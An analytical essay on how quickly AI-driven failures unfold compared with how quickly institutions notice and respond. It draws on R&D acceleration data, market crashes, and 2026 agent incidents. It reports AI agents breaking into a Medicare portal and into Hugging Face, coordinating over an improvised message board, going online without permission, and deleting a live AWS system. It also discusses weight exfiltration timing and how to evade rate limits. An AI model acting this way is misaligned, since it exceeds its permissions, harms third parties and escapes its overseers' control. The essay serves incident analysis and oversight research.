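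External services often limit how many requests an account can make. If a service allows 60 requests a minute, collecting 100,000 records one at a time takes almost 28 hours, however fast the agent thinks. Twenty accounts would cut that to 1.4 hours, if the service didn't notice they were linked.

People also take time to answer. If any one of many people could help, an agent can shorten this wait by asking them all at once. Suppose each person takes a day to reply on average, and is equally likely to reply at any moment until they do. If the agent asks 100 people, the first reply arrives after about 14 minutes on average (24 hours ÷ 100). Real replies would come mostly during office hours, so a message sent at midnight would wait longer. An agent that needs one particular person, such as the only employee who can unlock a system, can't shorten the wait this way.

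Faster thinking does not shorten waits set by rules. Banks may hold large payments until the next working day, contracts have notice periods, and official bodies have fixed procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on its emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Analysing the trial data faster would not have shortened the notice period. But legal waits mainly slow down people who obey the law. An agent that steals money doesn't give notice, though a bank may still hold the payment.

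Manufacturing is probably the slowest of these parts. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, cites Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and could already build and staff factories, so three years is close to a best case for people.

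### Five researchers imagine a faster company

AI research combines thinking with waiting, and outsiders have studied its speed more closely than that of any harmful process. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking. The scenario provided extra chips to run the copies, while the computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

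Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit. One said that jobs were already queuing for chips, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up. Together they guessed that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. If the extra labour sped up everything except the experiments 900-fold, then by Amdahl's law experiments would account for about 50% of the time research takes now under the low guess and 5% under the high one.

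The researchers' answers differed partly because they disagreed about how much better experiments could get. Most of the time in a small experiment goes to writing the code, so a company with fast programmers could run many more of them. But some methods only work at scale. One researcher's example was training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Some thought that companies already choose their experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better would help a lot.

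Five people from the interviewers' own network are a small and biased sample. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviewers also asked them to assume AI workers with exactly human skills, but real systems are much better than people at some parts of research and worse at others.

### What two companies reported in autumn 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models.

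The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of ability. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

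METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

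That last finding bears most directly on Amdahl's law, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The company said its redactions protect information that could help other AI developers go faster.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

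Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs without people.

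The report and the interview can both be right, because AI can do much of the work without changing the overall pace if the remaining parts set that pace. Things may also have changed between October and late November. However, four releases in five weeks don't show that ability is growing faster, because the models differ in how they trade speed against depth. The report is better evidence on pace because it rests on measurements, but it is slightly older.

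Anthropic's doubling matches the lowest speed-up that Forethought's interviewees gave, even though the company has far less than 900 times as much labour. If partial automation has already doubled the pace, their lowest guess for full automation now looks too low. Other forecasters were also too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

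### How much faster must the researchers be?

If experiments hold research back, researchers must have sped up by much more than research has. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who stresses that others at METR disagree, works out what this implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments, researchers who coded instantly could at most double their output of both. Code output rose eightfold, so the other work cannot be that strict a bottleneck.

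However, the extra code may be worth less than the old code. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa finds each of these reasons somewhat plausible, but still estimates that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

To get from faster researchers to faster research, Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

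speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about 10 times. That estimate is for doubling the growth of overall ability. Because ability also grows when a company trains on more chips, doubling its growth takes a two- to threefold speed-up in finding better algorithms. If thinking and experiments matter equally in that search, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that speed-up. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa cites an earlier METR experiment in which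 developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Greenblatt's formula puts no upper limit on the overall speedup, whereas Amdahl's law does. The table sets both so that overall speed doubles when researchers work 3.5 times as fast. For Amdahl's law, this means that about 30% of the work does not speed up. The table holds computing power constant.

| Researchers' speed | Speed of research with 30% fixed | Speed of research under Greenblatt's formula |
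|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 45 |

A doubling fits both columns, so we can't tell from METR's result which one is right. The difference at 10 times (2.7 against 3.5) is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. We would need results from much faster researchers to tell whether there is a ceiling.

Faster research yields better AI researchers. Without a ceiling, the gains can compound, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If 30% of research time is fixed, research levels off at 3.3 times its old pace until the company gets more chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which under the formula makes research 1.6 times faster each year even if thinking gets no faster.

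### Slow institutions and two opposite conclusions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow effects in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new method first has to become a useful product, and adopting it then means changing how people work, how they organise and what the law allows. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, an AI company could double its research speed without the rest of the world changing much faster.

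MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow but find this alarming. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade while people and official timetables keep their old pace. They compare this to a twentieth century in which technology advanced as it did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

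They base their forecast on the amount of thinking AI does. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two totals are about equal, research effort would grow much faster. Extra thinking helps less where the work has to wait for experiments, so they expect uneven progress, but they think enough fields would speed up to produce a century of progress in a decade.

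The AI 2027 group answers the bottleneck problem differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from using chips more efficiently, a trend that better researchers can continue. The group also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no more chips, and most said somewhat faster. The group expects such modest gains to compound until superintelligence arrives in about a year. Factories and regulations don't slow this stage, because it happens inside data centres.

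A superintelligent system again faces physical limits when it tries to change the economy. In the scenario, it gets money from eager investors, support from governments that fear falling behind China, and factories by buying or converting existing ones. It might also operate in special zones exempt from ordinary regulations. The scenario's estimate is that it could do in one year what took Ford three, though the post's author is sceptical. The three-year figure comes from a historical case, while the one-year figure depends on a series of people agreeing quickly.

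Even at the faster pace, a quarterly board would meet about four times before the factories were running. At Willow Run's pace, it would meet 12 times, but a federal rule that took the average time GAO found would still need another year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for changes that need an institution's cooperation. A hospital has to decide to use an AI system for diagnosis, so the hospital's pace limits how quickly the system affects patients. But an attacker can break into the hospital's computers without its cooperation. Slow institutions give little protection against failures of that kind and mostly delay the response.

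### Failures that are mostly digital

Astral Codex Ten predicts that hacking will alarm people before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, partly because hacking needs no laboratory supplies. The table sorts some possible failures by what they have to wait for. The times are rough illustrations, except for Willow Run's.

| Failure | What it waits for | Possible wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files the agent can already reach | Almost nothing | Seconds |
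| Copying a model's weights | Network speed | About an hour |
| Tricking any one of many employees | The first reply | Minutes to hours |
| Emptying bank accounts | Banks' limits and holds | Up to several working days |
| Making a dangerous pathogen | Deliveries and laboratory work | Weeks or longer |
| Building an industrial base | Factories and machines | Three years at Willow Run |

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 was mostly digital. In the phases Anthropic described, the AI worked for 18 to 30 minutes for each minute the human operator worked. If the two never worked at the same time, the operator accounted for 3 to 5% of the total time, so by Amdahl's law a faster AI could have sped up those phases by a factor of at most 19 to 31. The real limit was probably lower, because the AI's hours included waiting for the targets' computers, which faster thinking would not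 shorten.

All the times in the table assume that the agent already has what it needs to start. An intruder may spend months looking for a way in. That search is partly thinking, which AI shortens, and partly waiting for someone to make a mistake. A quick digital failure is also not always permanent, since a company with good backups can restore deleted files even after the last one is gone. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model, so theft is harder to remedy than deletion, even when the theft takes longer.

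Defenders can deliberately add waiting time, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a company's network. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 GB, or 4,000 gigabits, so copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 67 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 4.6 days. Someone who checks the traffic every morning would have time to notice, but a board that meets quarterly would be far too slow. The limit would also delay legitimate transfers, such as sending a large dataset to a customer. It would have to apply to the company's combined traffic, because a thief who copied a piece from each of 25 servers, as the spies in AI 2027 do, could otherwise finish in about four and a half hours.

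## What have fast failures and crisis exercises shown so far?

Few failures leave a record precise enough to compare how long the harm took with how long people took to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. The best records come from financial markets, where exchanges record the time of every trade and computers were doing serious damage within minutes, long before AI agents existed.

### Two market failures that took less than an hour

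In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. E-Mini futures are contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings, a fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Investors taking lasting positions sold about 80,000 in total in those 13 minutes and bought only about 50,000.

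At 2:45:28 an automatic check at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but not complete them. The pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The price then began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway. The pause did not cover individual shares, which had their own crisis from about 2:45.

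The regulators took much longer to explain the crash. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 12 days after the crash and the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after it. The exchange's check only had to detect that a cascade of automatic sales was about to push the price past a preset limit, so it did not need an explanation.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such check. On 1 August 2012 its software placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). That morning's orders had activated old code still on one of Knight's servers. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the system kept sending orders while technicians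 looked for the fault. Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop the orders because it was not connected to the software that placed them.

If the loss grew evenly, at about $10 million a minute ($460 million ÷ 45 minutes), stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Knight could also have caught the error before trading began. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails about it before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

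Knight's decision cycle of about 45 minutes was far shorter than any board's or regulator's, but it was still too long. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with the firm 441 days after the event.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in less than two days in March 2023. On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

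The regulator therefore decided while the bank was still failing, which shows that a public body can act within two days if it has the legal power and can see what is happening. But the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that in the years before the failure, supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

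Many of the bank's depositors were start-ups with the same investors and worries, and they could move their money online. They reacted to the same signal at the same time, as copies of an AI model with a common flaw would. No AI system was involved, and no depositor had to think unusually fast.

### The Medicare breach

The most detailed timeline of an AI agent incident comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026 at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them chronologically.

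Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent could read parts of the portal's program files and create a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

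OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the message the next afternoon, a Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. They started to test the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

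| Stage | Days | Share of the 92 days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 | 59% |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | 29 | 32% |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 1.5 | 2% |
| From reading the email to telling the Prime Minister's office | 7.5 | 8% |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that using a public mailbox was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. About nine-tenths of the delay happened inside OpenAI. A 15-day reporting deadline like those in California and the EU, running from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by two weeks but would not have shortened the first 54 days.

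The agent's speed made little difference to how the incident unfolded. A human hacker taking 50 times as long would have finished the break-in in about two days, still seven weeks before OpenAI recorded it. The number of runs probably mattered more. A person checking one run per second would need almost 32 years to check a billion, so the company depended on automated searches, and it searched for this kind of incident only after the fact.

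Services Australia's security centre operates 24 hours a day, but that didn't help either, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The agent had finished within about an hour, but Services Australia was only starting to repair the weakness in the portal 87 days later. Until then, someone else could have found the same way in.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

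In another incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into systems belonging to other companies' customers. OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in about late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

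Here the institution finished a decision cycle before the most serious harm. It noticed the problem and passed it to people who could stop the test, but their decision turned out to be wrong. Faster meetings or a longer warning would have helped only if somebody had interpreted the evidence differently.

In another incident earlier in the year, a swarm of agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In such a case, an outside regulator's response depends on a journalist finding the story.

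Even the basic timeline of an incident can be hard to get. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US Congress, asked when the agent in the Hugging Face case had first reached the internet, when the company had found out and when it had fully stopped the agent. On 2 September, the office called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs.

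*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution. Deleting a system usually takes minutes, so most of the 13 hours probably went on recovery. A supervisor who noticed at once might have shortened the outage without preventing it.

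### Which stage took longest

The table measures each case from the start of the harm, except for the Hugging Face breach, where the warnings came first.

| Case | How long the harm took | When somebody noticed | When someone with authority decided | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash (E-Mini) | 13 minutes | 13 minutes, by an automatic check | The same second, under a preset rule | Price turned after a 5-second pause |
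| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | During the 45 minutes, after unread warnings | Within 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Under 2 days | Public from the start | Under 2 days | Under 2 days |
| AWS outage | 13 hours | Unclear | Unclear | 13 hours |
| Medicare portal | About an hour | Up to 54 days | 83 days, when OpenAI reported it | Repairs under way after 87 days |
| Hugging Face | Unclear | About late May, then 27 June | 27 June, to let the test continue | After the July breach |

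In the financial cases, the harm was visible as it happened, and people or machines with the power to stop it did so within two days. With the Medicare portal, noticing the problem took the longest, and telling the victim took the second longest. Waiting for a scheduled meeting doesn't seem to have caused any of these delays, and even a committee that met every day in July 2026 would have had nothing about Medicare to discuss.

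Warnings reached someone at Knight, Silicon Valley Bank and OpenAI well before the worst of the harm, but no rule tied those warnings to an action. The futures exchange had such a rule and applied it in less than a second.

All these cases are far smaller than the failures that worry writers on AI risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain with effort and expense, and a "strict" one is permanent, as in human extinction. The AI incidents here are at most deviations. Responders to a larger failure would probably get more attention and resources, but they might also have to work with damaged communications, and a capable agent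 could try to hide from them, which Knight's software could not do.

The cases are also not a random sample. Incidents that nobody has noticed have no timeline, so the true delays before discovery may be longer than the recorded ones. The bias can also run the other way, since an agent that a supervisor stops after ten seconds rarely makes the news. Companies that search their old logs will report more incidents than those that don't. The table shows that a delay of 54 days can happen, but not how often such delays occur.

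### RAND's two-hour crises

No government has yet had to respond to a large-scale loss of control, so researchers use exercises to study what officials might do. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that matches people at every intellectual task. The players act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the US President in a crisis.

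*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025 with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 7 were current or former principals, 10 were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the twelve people in the third group were junior analysts.

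Each session lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

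The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as one against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought they could not both deter China and seek its help, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have undermined their response in the second. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action.

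They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Most of the other things they wanted did not exist, including a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first and a dependable way to shut down particular machines, which private companies own and often import. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two sessions they discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed over whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

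All four groups raised the problems of attribution, shutdown and cooperation with China, so these concerns probably don't depend on who took part. But every group had the same basic script, and RAND's analysts decided afterwards which points had mattered most. RAND also chose a scenario that leaned towards loss of control, so the sessions aren't evidence of how likely that is.

The exercises are least informative about time, because their designers set the schedule. The committee has already assembled when play begins, so the exercises leave out the time needed to notice the attack, pass the news up and call a meeting. The session also ends before anyone carries out a decision. It therefore covers only deliberation, which gets less than an hour per turn after the briefings. The script also reveals the culprit after exactly one week. Real investigators might still be guessing when the committee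 met for the second time, since regulators needed 147 days to explain the flash crash fully, even with the trading records.

RAND plans to vary some of these conditions. In later runs, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether knowing this improves their decisions. Testing the other stages would require a different kind of exercise, such as sending an unannounced message to a government inbox on a Thursday night and timing how long it takes to reach a minister.

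### Preparing for a loss of control and detecting one

The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue had to judge how serious the alert was without an agreed industry standard. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write down how staff should pass on a concern and rehearse the process regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In that case, how soon somebody notices matters more than anything that happens afterwards.

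A scale of warning levels could give staff and officials a shared threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes one running from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures don't work). The scale is based on seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The Medicare breach fits neither level neatly, because the agent was internal but the system it broke into was real. The institute also ran two tabletop exercises, which revealed large gaps in policymakers' understanding of the risk.

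The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If so, a board or regulator would have many decision cycles to respond, and the speed of any one event would matter less. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since they built up over several months with several warnings. But a gradual build-up can include sudden episodes, such as the break-in at the Medicare portal, which took an hour. The levels also rank only how serious the signs are, not how quickly one level might follow another.

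Governments that don't want to rely on developers would need their own means of detection. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could spot a loss of control from public information. They conclude that this is partly feasible, but that outsiders cannot do it in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone, because the most revealing records, such as a model's internal logs, belong to companies. They rate activity at an inhuman pace as a poor warning sign because it is easy to mimic. Doing far more than a task requires is a better sign.

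Their paper, dated 23 June 2026, notes that there was no confirmed real-world loss of control on which to test their methods. The agent had broken into the Medicare portal four days earlier, but OpenAI's record of it came up to seven weeks after the paper. Whether that breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition, but no outsider could have considered it at the time.

The specialists had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the strongest models, since an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. This could cut detection time from weeks to something closer to the length of an incident. But the providers would have to take part, and they are not the organisations that now look for AI risks. The method would also miss an agent running on its own hardware.
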